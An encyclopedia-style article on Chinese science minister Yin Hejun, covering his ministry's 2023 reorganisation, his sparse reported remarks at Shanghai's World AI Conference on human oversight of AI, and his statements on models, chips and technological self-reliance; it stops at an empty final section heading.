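# Yin Hejun's speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

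## Yin Hejun, his ministry and the Shanghai conference

Yin Hejun (阴和俊), an engineer, has been China's minister of science and technology since 24 October 2023. As minister he has taken part in the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a state-backed event that Shanghai has held every year since 2018. WAIC is part trade fair and part forum, and since 2024 governments have also met there to discuss how to govern AI. Press accounts of Yin's remarks at WAIC are short, and the remarks are easy to confuse with those of other officials who spoke there or with documents that China released at the conference.

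### From the Academy to the ministry

Yin was born in Shanxi province in 1963. He earned a doctorate in electromagnetic fields and microwave technology in 1995 at the Institute of Electronics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the state's largest research organisation), and became the institute's director in 2001. Since then he has moved between research management and political office. He was a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) from November 2015, a vice mayor of Beijing in 2017 and deputy Party secretary of Tianjin from October 2018. In December 2020 he returned to the Academy as a vice president with the rank of minister.

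Yin became Party secretary of MOST, the leader of the Communist Party group inside the ministry, on 7 October 2023. His predecessor, Wang Zhigang, remained minister, the head of the government department, until 24 October, when Yin took over that post as well. Yin has held both since. *科技部党组召开会议传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神*, by the *Science and Technology Daily* reporter 刘 (2026), describes a meeting of the Party group that he chaired on 30 October 2026, while still in both posts.

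### What the ministry kept and what it lost

Yin took over the ministry during a reorganisation that China's parliament had approved in March 2023. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets up a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. The commission deliberates on national science strategy and policy, decides the state's strategic research tasks and coordinates the national laboratories, while the ministry does its executive work. In an explanation to lawmakers published on the government site gov.cn, State Councilor Xiao Jie attributed the reorganisation to international competition in science and "external containment and suppression".

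The new commission replaced several government steering groups. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) explains that those groups mainly coordinated, whereas the commission makes policy and can issue regulations in its own name. The State Council, China's cabinet, therefore lost responsibility for the overall design of science policy to the Party. The commission now reports to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over MOST, according to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023).

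The ministry's duties changed too. The Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily* (人民日报), published the new division of duties in *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). MOST kept responsibilities including basic research, the national laboratories, the major national science projects, research integrity and international scientific cooperation. It handed agricultural science policy to the agriculture ministry and the recruitment of foreign experts to the labour ministry. The loss that matters most for AI is planning and policy for the development and industrialisation of high technology, which went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) along with the guidance of the country's high-tech zones.

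The central authorities published the restructuring details for MIIT and four other bodies only on 13 October 2023, six days after Yin became Party secretary, and MOST's own plan was still to come. In *MoSTly done* (2023), the consultancy Trivium China took the long delay as a sign of bargaining between ministries.

Sources disagree about whether the ministry came out weaker. CSET's introduction to the plan says it did, and The Diplomat (2023) went further, describing a ministry relegated to administrative duties for the commission. By contrast, Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* describes MOST as becoming "leaner but more powerful", and MacroPolo (2024), a research group on China's economy and politics, found that it had given up project management and focused more on high-level strategy. Naughton and colleagues take a middle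 position. They write that MOST lost money and day-to-day control over projects but gains importance from staffing the office of a commission that Xi Jinping would probably chair. This reading seems the most convincing because it fits the list of duties that the ministry kept and lost. It also explains how the ministry could shift from running projects towards planning without becoming the body that makes the decisions.

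The ministry's strongest role in AI is in research. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the aim of global leadership by 2030. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the plan began a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation that lasted until early 2020. A speaker's biography in Yuan's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) shows that MOST has a strategic advisory committee on "new generation" AI. At a Beijing forum in March 2024, MOST vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke of research tasks ranging from basic theory, through technology shared across industries, to finished applications, according to the summary in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), published by the China Development Research Foundation (中国发展研究基金会).

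Yin himself gave a similar picture at a press conference on 29 September 2026. *科技部部长阴和俊：体系化布局一批国家重大科技任务* (刘 and 操, 2026) reports that he named AI, quantum technology and biomanufacturing as frontier fields in which the state would organise research on core technologies. His list of basic research tasks included "intelligent scientist systems", meaning AI that does scientific work.

### Who else has a hand in AI

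MOST shares responsibility for AI policy with at least four other bodies. MIIT oversees industry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and what AI services may put on it, and the foreign ministry handles diplomacy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in 2026 with a US–China dialogue on AI safety in mind, adds the army and the ministries of state security and public security.

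Two recent policy documents give some idea of how Chinese agencies divide the work at home. Trivium China reported that CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions in May 2026 that lay the groundwork for China's first policy framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. MOST was not among them, nor was it among the eight issuers of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its absence fits the 2023 transfer of duties, but two documents are a small sample, and a science ministry would not be expected to lead on manufacturing.

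MOST has been more visible abroad. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* notes that its vice-minister Wu was China's lead delegate at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI in 2024, the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Beijing's official summary listed MOST next, ahead of NDRC, CAC and MIIT, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The order of that list is weak evidence of each agency's influence at the talks, but together with Bletchley it suggests that the ministry's remaining responsibility for international scientific cooperation extends to AI.

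### What a minister's speech is evidence of

A minister in this system speaks for policy that others have largely settled. In October 2026, for example, Yin convened a Party group meeting to pass on the decisions of a Central Committee plenum, though the meeting was not specifically about AI. According to 刘's report, the ministry's officials were told to bring their thinking and actions into line with Xi's speech and the Party centre's decisions. The ministry had to apply those decisions to its own work, such as the science plan for 2026 to 2030.

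A speech by Yin is fairly good evidence of what the Chinese state was willing to say in public at the time. It can also show which parts of the common line MOST chose to stress and which research programmes the ministry had under way. A change in wording from one year to the next may reflect a change higher up.

The speech is poor evidence of Yin's private opinion, because it would read the same whether he believed every word or had argued against some of it inside the ministry. When he talks about regulating AI products, he can commit only MOST, because CAC, MIIT and NDRC have been writing such rules. If he leaves out content controls or factory automation, the omission is hard to interpret, because he may only be keeping to his own ministry's business.

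However, Naughton and colleagues expected ministers to make up most of the new commission's members, and MOST officials to run its office. If they were right, Yin is closer to science policymaking than an ordinary minister would be, and his speeches may give early notice of new policy. But the authorities had not announced the commission's membership when Naughton and colleagues wrote, and even a seat on it would not show which ideas were his.

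### How the conference changed in 2024

WAIC began in 2018 as a three-day event for Shanghai's AI industry. Yuan reports that it drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries, but the article reads as promotion and relies on the organisers. In 2019 the organisers put Jack Ma of Alibaba and Elon Musk of Tesla on stage together, and the 2020 edition went online. Throughout these years the conference centred on forums, an exhibition hall and prizes.

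The July 2023 conference was still of this kind. Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) lists an opening and a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions (one on technological innovation and one on industrial development), ten themed forums and a larger number of smaller ones. More than 400 exhibitors took part. The programme included forums on AI governance and the ethics of science, but no meeting of governments. Shanghai's co-sponsors were NDRC, MIIT, MOST, CAC, the Academy of Sciences, the Academy of Engineering and the China Association for Science and Technology, but not the foreign ministry.

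By June 2024 the event had a new name, the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and nine ministries and agencies now hosted it with the city. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry director, was presenting it to the press. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), Sun announced that the high-level meeting would include a forum on global governance, where government officials and leaders of international organisations would set out their policies. He said a representative of Yin's ministry, MOST, would chair the forum, but did not name the person.

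The change gave the science minister a diplomatic reason to attend, which the earlier trade event had not. It came as Beijing was putting forward its own principles for AI. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month Yin took office, and the organisers released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the opening of the 2024 conference.

WAIC has risen in rank since then. Premier Li Qiang gave a keynote speech at the opening in July 2025, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). The chair's statement for 2026, published by 新华社 (Xinhua) as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), records that Xi himself gave a keynote speech at that July's opening, with the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general among the guests.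 The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. The foreign ministry is now the first host listed, followed by NDRC and MIIT, according to *中国与世界共创"年轻的事业"* (2026) on 人民网, the *People's Daily* website.

This limits the record of Yin's speeches. When a premier or president opens the conference, reporters write about that leader, and a minister's remarks at a later forum may get a sentence or nothing. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), a report on that year's main forum, quotes an industry vice-minister, Ke Jixin, at some length and does not mention Yin. Ke talked about algorithms, computing, data and a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI, which an outsider might have expected the science ministry to cover.

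### The conference of July 2023

WAIC 2023 opened on 6 July, three months before Yin returned to the ministry as its Party secretary. Wang Zhigang was then the minister, and Yin was at the Academy. The ministry and the Academy both co-sponsored the conference that year, so either might naturally have sent a speaker, and Yin could in principle have represented the Academy.

The press coverage does not mention a speech by an official from MOST or the Academy. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a *Shanghai Daily* report, names the city's Party secretary Chen Jining, Musk, and executives from Huawei and Microsoft among the speakers. The only national official whose speech it reports is Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister at MIIT. *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (王, 2023), in the *China Securities Journal*, also quotes Xu but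 nobody from MOST or the Academy. These news stories are not complete speaker lists, so they don't rule out a MOST or Academy official speaking at one of the smaller forums.

According to 王, Xu told the opening ceremony that China was steadily producing new results in AI chips, development frameworks and general-purpose large models (the models behind chatbots). Xu said MIIT would next push for hardware and software that work together, and would build a complete domestic supply chain from chips through algorithm frameworks to large models.

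That was the industry ministry's programme and should be attributed to Xu. No speech by Yin at the 2023 conference is known, and the first WAIC he could attend as minister opened on 4 July 2024.

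## What Yin is reported to have said at the conference

The only known records of Yin's remarks at WAIC are one quoted sentence from 2024 and a two-sentence summary from 2025. No full text has been found for either year, and no known report of the 2026 conference describes him speaking.

### The sentence from 2024

Xinhua quoted Yin in *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), a news report dated 6 July, the third day of the conference. Yin said that views on AI may differ but "one consensus is clear": for AI to be safe and useful, people have to keep it "always subject to human oversight". He added that reaching that goal "demands a collaborative approach from nations worldwide".

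Xinhua gives these words in English, presumably in translation, and does not say at which session Yin spoke. He may have been at the forum on global governance, since a representative of his ministry was due to chair it. He may also have been at a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 nations. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports that the roundtable discussed "safety bottom lines", meaning limits that AI should not cross.

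No Chinese original or longer account of the speech has been found. Even the English report on the conference in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of Yin's own ministry, does not quote him. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) instead quotes Premier Li Qiang, the Tsinghua University governance scholar Xue Lan, the computer scientist Raj Reddy and two company executives.

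### Who agrees, and on what

In the quoted remarks, Yin does not say who shares the consensus. Xinhua reports that attendees from across the world endorsed China's proposals, but that is the agency's own claim, and guests at a Chinese state conference are not a fair sample of world opinion.

There was better evidence for Yin's statement elsewhere. More than 25 countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023 on working together and finding a common approach to oversight, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The UN General Assembly then adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity that July. Concordia AI notes that each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, along with more than a hundred other countries. Governments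 could evidently agree on general language about safe AI, and Yin claimed little more than that.

People who disagree about what to worry about can still endorse Yin's sentence. On a panel at the 2024 conference, for example, the computer scientist Andrew Yao named three kinds of risk: a worsening of existing internet problems, social upheaval such as unemployment, and a threat to human survival, according to the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2024). Reddy thought researchers should concentrate on making people more productive, perhaps tenfold.

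"Oversight" can also refer to very different requirements. A light version would require someone to review samples of a system's output afterwards. A stricter version would require a person to approve every important action in advance, which becomes impractical when a system takes thousands of actions an hour. An even stricter version would require a guarantee that people can stop or correct the system at any moment.

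Oversight could also mean state supervision, which China already practises. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the authorities, and regulators test the models before release. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. However, that process mainly checks for banned content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and the internet regulator CAC, not Yin's ministry, runs it.

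Yin does not specify which of these versions he means. "Always" suggests that every AI system is included, though a spam filter and an autonomous weapon do not need the same supervision. He does not say whether the overseer should be the developer, the user, a national regulator or an international body. He also does not say what should happen when oversight fails, for example whether someone must shut the system down or warn other governments. This last omission is awkward because he describes oversight as a joint task for all countries.

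A more specific commitment was possible. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, which at least identified the systems covered and the governments responsible. Yin may have been more specific in the rest of his speech, which nobody has published.

### "Oversight" or "control"

Yin may not have used a Chinese word for "oversight". Since October 2023 Chinese officials had been using a set phrase about human control. In the Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks developers to ensure that AI is 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". RTHK's headline on vice-minister Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley a few weeks later was "Humans must control AI", and in January 2024 Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos. Officials have continued to use the phrase. China submitted the Initiative to a UN science and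 technology panel that met in November 2025 (China, 2025), and Xi told the 2026 conference that AI must be "always under human control", according to Renmin University of China (2026).

Yin's sentence has the same structure. "Always subject to" is a natural translation of 始终处于…之下, so only the noun differs. A minister speaking for settled policy would probably use its established wording.

However, official translators usually write "control" for this phrase, so "oversight" could mean that Yin said something else. Official Chinese also has separate words for supervision. The Initiative asks both for human control and for technology that people can review, supervise and trace. Xinhua's *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi drew the same distinction in September 2024, calling for AI that is "controllable" and for technology that "can be supervised".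 "Oversight" can also mean state regulation. Less than two weeks after Xinhua quoted Yin, a Party plenum called, in the official English version, for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". That sense fits Yin's sentence less well, because it refers to *human* oversight.

"Control" is probably the closer translation, though the Chinese original could show otherwise. Control is the stricter demand. A bank that reviews an AI system's lending decisions once a month has some oversight of it, but to have control, its staff would need to be able to stop a loan before the bank pays it out. If Yin said "control", he was repeating the government's standard line, whereas "oversight" would be a slightly softer version of it.

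### Zhou Bowen on the risks

Xinhua placed Yin's sentence directly after remarks by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Zhou listed data leaks, privacy and copyright breaches, disinformation, and bias and discrimination, and mentioned growing concern about jobs. This order makes human oversight look like the answer to Zhou's list. Oversight would help with some of these problems, such as biased decisions that a person could catch, but it would do little about unemployment.

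According to the *Xinmin Evening News*, Zhou also brought up science-fiction films in his speech in which AI escapes control and people lose their autonomy. He said the risks he had described were beginning to show but were still mostly potential. He cited the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of scientists and public figures ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Zhou mainly argued that safety work had fallen far behind. He showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety techniques such as guardrails and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) were fragmented and came after the fact. Under his "AI-45° law", the two should rise together, roughly along the diagonal. Short departures are acceptable, but staying below the line for long leaves safety behind,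 and staying above it for long holds back development and industrial use. He attributed the imbalance to a large gap in investment, saying that safety research gets less talent and computing power and has less commercial appeal.

He then described three stages on the way to trustworthy AI. In the first, developers train models to follow human preferences. In the second, researchers intervene in a system to find out what causes its behaviour. In the third, the system can examine its own conduct and the risks it creates. Zhou said that the field was mostly at the first stage, with some attempts at the second.

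Yin's call for human oversight "always" looks ambitious because the techniques for it were still immature, according to scientists at the same conference. At a forum held there by Concordia AI (2024), a panel of Chinese and American researchers agreed that existing techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Zhou closed the forum by warning of malicious use, risks to society as a whole and a potential loss of control.

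The *Xinmin* account also includes what Zhou said about loss of control, which was the part closest to Yin's point. Xinhua's English report left this out and may have cut Yin's speech just as heavily.

### Ma Zhaoxu's sharper tone

Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke at the main forum on AI governance. Xinhua reports that he strongly opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate the rules unilaterally or "create exclusionary alliances". He also denounced malicious interference in other countries' initiatives. He said that every nation had a right to develop and use AI on fair terms, and that developing countries needed more say. Xinhua does not report him naming a culprit, though it follows his remarks with an analyst's comment on the United States' competition with China.

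In his quoted sentence, Yin criticizes no one. He says "we", acknowledges that people see AI differently, and asks for cooperation because everyone shares the problem. Ma also wants cooperation, but he complains that some governments are obstructing it. This difference fits their jobs, since Yin's ministry handles scientific exchange with other countries, while Ma's defends China's position against them.

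But this compares one sentence with a longer set of remarks, both picked by a reporter. Ma's complaints were also common official language at the time. A Xinhua commentary on the 2024 conference attacked technological monopoly, unilateral sanctions and the "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for tight controls on a narrow range of technologies. Yin could easily have said something similar in the unquoted part of his speech.

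### Chairing the meeting in 2025

The 2025 record covers Yin's role better than his words. He chaired the high-level meeting on the afternoon of 26 July, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025). WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, had direct knowledge of the meeting because its deputy director general, Wang Binying, spoke there. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), the foreign ministry's text of Ma's speech that day, opens with greetings to Yin and then to Gong Zheng, Shanghai's mayor.

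WIPO lists three subjects for discussion:

- cooperation on innovation, to spread the benefits of AI;
- inclusive development, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it;
- joint governance, to keep AI working for the common good.

These are almost word for word the goals of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed that morning. Ma listed the same three goals in his speech when he invited countries to help set it up. Yin's meeting therefore seems to have served partly to gather support for the new body.

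Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) is the only known source for what Yin said, and it summarises his remarks without quoting them. He spoke about the importance of AI governance, discussed the Global AI Governance Initiative and called for deeper cooperation in science and technology. He also argued that technological monopolies and "AI divides" were major challenges.

Yin's complaint about monopolies brings him much closer to what Ma said in 2024. In his 2025 speech, Ma did not mention monopolies, criticised "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" in one sentence, and spent most of his time promoting the new organisation. Any difference in tone between the two men in 2024 was therefore not a fixed division of labour.

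Concordia AI's summary of Yin's remarks does not mention human oversight. The summary is only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had dropped the subject. Participants at the meeting did discuss risk prevention and controllability, though Concordia AI found that the official account gave these topics little emphasis. Li had also said that morning that humanity should always control AI.

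Other officials from Yin's ministry took part in the 2025 conference, and their words are easy to mistake for his. One vice-minister spoke at a session on the frontiers of science. Another, Long Teng, met Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, and told him that China attached great importance to both the development and the safety of AI. According to the account of that meeting, it was Hinton who said that AI "must remain under human control".

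Reports of attendance in 2025 differ, mostly because they count different things. Concordia AI reports that over 30 other countries and international organisations attended the meeting Yin chaired, while WIPO reports more than 40. The organisations could account for the difference if Concordia AI's figure covers only countries, but neither source explains its count.

Around 40 delegations is a reasonable figure for Yin's meeting. Larger figures cover the whole conference, including scientists and businesspeople. China Daily reported more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, and *共同推进人工智能发展和治理* (崔, 沈 and 陈, 2025) gives similar rounded figures. WIPO gives a lower total for the conference of more than 1,200 participants from over 40 countries and regions, which may come from an earlier tally.

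### No confirmed role in 2026

It is not established whether Yin spoke at or chaired the high-level meeting of 18 July 2026. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Liu gave remarks and that around 80 countries and international organisations took part, roughly twice WIPO's figure for the year before. It does not name a chair or mention Yin.

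Yin does not appear in accounts of the previous day either. Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026), a captioned photo set, shows the visiting leaders who addressed the opening ceremony. China Daily quotes only two officials from the main forum, Ke Jixin of the industry ministry and Chen Jie, a Shanghai vice-mayor.

These omissions do not show that Yin was absent, because the foreign ministry publishes such notices to report what its own officials did. Its notice for the previous year, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), does not mention Yin either, although he chaired that meeting. He may have chaired again in 2026, but no known source confirms it.

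## What his writing and press conferences add on innovation, models and computing

Yin has set out his priorities for innovation, large models and computing mostly in articles, interviews and press conferences. The known reports of his WAIC remarks contain almost nothing on these subjects. His statements elsewhere are therefore the best evidence of what he wants, though they don't show what he told the audience in Shanghai.

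### An essay in the internet regulator's magazine

Yin published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that CAC oversees, after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, probably in late 2023 or 2024. According to an English summary by Concordia AI, Yin reviewed China's past AI policy, main achievements and plans. He cited recent rules on the ethics of science and technology, and wrote that China was advancing AI legislation in an orderly way.

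The summary gives no details of his plans for computing, data or basic research, which he covered in later statements. The essay mentions general-purpose AI only briefly, mostly in connection with language models. Yin seems to have thought of AI as a way to do many existing things better, and much less as a machine that could do everything.

Yin argued that governing AI deserved the same emphasis as developing it, but he warned against letting "improper governance" hold back innovation. He called AI the "largest variable in the restructuring of overall national competitiveness" and a new focus of competition between great powers, and he invoked the principle that "development is the greatest security". The implied reasoning is that a country that falls behind in AI becomes less secure, so a rule that slows AI down can do harm even if officials wrote it for safety.

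This is hard to disagree with, since nobody defends improper governance, and Concordia AI does not mention any rule that Yin thought improper. His two principles also conflict in practice. Equal emphasis would sometimes mean delaying a product until someone has checked it, but if development is the greatest security, the delay is the bigger danger. A supporter of stricter rules could answer that a serious accident would also set development back.

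Yin was urging restraint in the magazine of CAC, an agency that writes many of the rules. This probably wasn't a dispute between his ministry and CAC, because CAC's magazine is unlikely to print an attack on CAC. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims that have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017, with the balance shifting according to the state of the economy and how China views its own technological strength. Yin's essay includes both aims but gives somewhat more weight to growth.

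On 28 October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing, and to improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. It creates no new binding obligations, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. That is close to the balance Yin had asked for.

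Yin wrote favourably of the Bletchley summit, mentioned talks with Britain, France and developing countries, and suggested expanding international cooperation on governance. Concordia AI found very little in the essay about the safety of the most advanced models. Yin came closer to that subject at WAIC in July 2024, in his sentence on human oversight.

### What "95 percent" leaves out

At a press conference on 18 September 2025, Yin said China had developed several world-class general-purpose AI models, some with accuracy above 95 per cent. He also said the country had created more than 100 "exemplary application scenarios" for AI, according to *High-tech drives nation's innovation capabilities* (Li, 2025). His examples of automation included a robotic system for loading and hauling in large open-pit mines.

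An accuracy figure is meaningful only for a specified task, and a general-purpose model can perform thousands. China Daily's account of the press conference does not identify the models, the test or who ran it. It also does not compare the models with foreign ones, which might have scored 95 per cent on the same test. Without these details, the figure cannot support the description "world-class".

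A bad system can still have a high accuracy score. If 2 per cent of a hospital's X-rays show a disease, a program that labels every X-ray healthy is 98 per cent accurate but useless. Errors also add up over longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.

The 100 scenarios are probably demonstration projects. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of a March 2024 speech, Yin's vice-minister Wu Zhaohui described building major demonstration scenarios as part of "AI Plus", the state's programme for spreading AI through the economy. A count of such projects measures official activity, but it doesn't show how many people use the systems, whether the systems save money, or whether anyone keeps using them once official support ends.

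Yin's figures on research spending are firmer, because statistical agencies use standard definitions for them. He said that China spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan (about $506 billion) on research and development in 2024, 48 per cent more than in 2020. China Daily reports that he ranked China tenth in 2024 for "comprehensive innovation capability", but his *People's Daily* article of November 2024 put it eleventh that year in the Global Innovation Index. The tenth place may come from a different index or a later edition.

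### Chips, algorithms and the plan for 2026–30

Yin was more specific about computing on 24 October 2025, at a press conference on a Party plenum. Li (2025), in *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*, reports that Yin promised more basic research in the 2026–30 Five-Year Plan period and work on two core technologies, "new model algorithms and high-end computing chips". The two are partial substitutes, because a more efficient algorithm gets more out of the same chip. This is valuable to China, which cannot freely buy the best chips.

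He also said China would carry "AI Plus" further into research, industry, consumption and people's livelihoods. On governance, he said that laws, policies, norms for using AI and ethical guidelines needed refining. He hoped to make AI "an international public good that benefits humanity".

Much of this was existing policy. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) encourage faster adoption of AI in nearly every industry up to 2035. They also call for more data, computing and talent, and for open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The economic planning agency NDRC, not Yin's ministry, presented the latest plans for the initiative in November 2026, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

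The recent figures on computing come from the industry ministry. According to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, vice-minister Ke Jixin said at WAIC in July 2026 that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, the part meant for AI. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) attributes the same figure, for the end of June, to another vice-minister, Xin Guobin. Neither report gives the precision of the calculations, which matters because chips do many more low-precision calculations per second than high-precision ones. Both also omit how much of the capacity is in use and how much runs on Chinese chips. The share running on Chinese chips would be the best measure of progress towards Yin's goal.

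Ke also counted more than 6,200 AI companies. In its October 2025 report on Yin's press conference, China Daily gave a figure of over 4,500 for the end of 2024. If both figures use the same definition of an AI company, the number grew by more than a third in about a year and a half.

Yin sounded more confident in 2026 than in 2024. In a Xinhua interview in July 2024, he said China's scientific and technological strength was "not yet strong enough" compared with the leading countries. On 29 September 2026, he told reporters that Chinese open-source large models led the world and that there had been new breakthroughs in chips, according to the business news outlet Yicai, citing Xinhua. He said the country was changing from a participant in world science into a pioneer and leader.

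His claim about models is correct but incomplete. The best open models are Chinese, but the strongest models overall are American and closed, and the Chinese ones trail them by some months. His claim about chips is too vague to check, because Yicai's report does not name a chip, a manufacturing process or a buyer. He evidently did not regard the chip problem as solved, since Yicai's second item, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that he also promised at the same press conference to remove every blockage between research and product in fields such as integrated circuits.

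### Basic research and AI for science

Yin often returns to basic research. China spent 221.2 billion yuan on it in 2023, up 9.3 per cent, according to figures published when he met reporters in March 2024 and cited by *Science and Technology Daily*. That was still only about 7 per cent of all research spending.

In September 2026 he wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* about how to increase research funding. TMTPost's summary of the article lists steady increases in central and local funding, stronger incentives for companies, and new ways for private donors to pay for research. Yin also wanted to combine competitive grants with stable long-term support, so that scientists do not depend entirely on winning grants.

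His clearest statement on computing for research is in the same article, where he proposed improving computing and data infrastructure so that scientists could use AI in more of their work. This would extend the use of computing beyond chatbots and factories, and it fits the "intelligent scientist systems" on his list of basic research tasks that month. The idea is not distinctively his, since Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had told China's academicians in July that AI should speed up scientific discovery, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

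### The case for self-reliance

Yin made his case for technological self-reliance most fully in the *People's Daily* article. He argued that innovation matters because it creates new industries, wins an advantage in global competition and keeps the country secure. On security, he complained that some countries were building a "small yard, high fence", pushing to decouple from China and suppressing its high-tech industry. He concluded that China had to keep the lifeline of its technology "firmly in its own hands".

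The description best fits the United States, though he did not name it. The US has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022.

His remedy was a state-led effort on what Chinese officials call "neck-choking" technologies, goods that foreign suppliers could withhold. He listed integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced materials, basic software and seeds. He separately listed AI, quantum technology and advanced semiconductors among the frontier fields in which he wanted China to achieve breakthroughs across the board. He also called for the government to buy more domestically developed products.

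The article ends with a section on openness, in which Yin proposed a research fund open to scientists worldwide, more foreign participation in national research programmes and more active efforts to attract foreign talent. He wanted more scientific cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He also encouraged international scientific organisations to set up in China and wanted the country to help write international rules.

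### Whether self-reliance fits with cooperation

In basic science, the two aims fit together fairly well. A Chinese laboratory can work with a French one without losing any of its ability, and a global research fund may even add to it. Open-source models also serve both aims, because foreign users get a useful model for free while Chinese companies keep the knowledge of how to build the next one.

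Cooperation is harder to reconcile with China's effort to replace foreign chips with its own. If that effort succeeds, foreign companies lose sales, and a government that prefers domestic products closes part of its market even to suppliers willing to sell. Yin can still call for cooperation, but he is offering much less of it in the technology large models depend on most.

The official reply is that other countries leave China no choice. This is a reasonable argument about chips. A buyer whose supplier has already cut off some deliveries has good reason to look for another source, and can do so while still wanting open trade. Yin can therefore argue for self-reliance and complain about technological monopolies, as he did at WAIC in 2025, without contradicting himself.

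However, the restrictions do not explain the whole programme. In 2017, years before the chip controls, China set a goal of leading the world in AI. In the *People's Daily* article, Yin mentions the restrictions only under security, and he justifies his ambition to win the global competition separately, in its own paragraph. In another *People's Daily* article, in August 2024, he described self-reliance in science and technology as the key to becoming a strong modern socialist country. That goal would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction. The reply is therefore a better defence of making chips at home than an explanation of why China wants to lead.

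It also leaves out how the policy looks from abroad. When Yin speaks of seizing the "commanding heights" of technology, as he did in September 2026, a foreign government may take this as a reason to keep its restrictions, which then strengthen his case for self-reliance. Ren (2025), in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, argues that the United States and China would do better to cooperate than to compete over access to technology such as AI. Cooperation may be better for the two countries together, but neither can count on the other to keep supplying what it needs.

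Yin's tone depends partly on his audience. Four weeks before his "commanding heights" remark, he led the Chinese delegation to a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in the United States, chaired by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. There he said that AI brought opportunities and challenges that countries urgently needed to face together, and that China would keep opening up its science, according to the news agency Cailian Press. He also offered China's help to build AI capacity around the world. The ministers agreed on principles for innovation policy and on teaching workers AI skills, neither of which requires a government to share its chips or give up its lead.

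## How his remarks compare with the Shanghai Declaration

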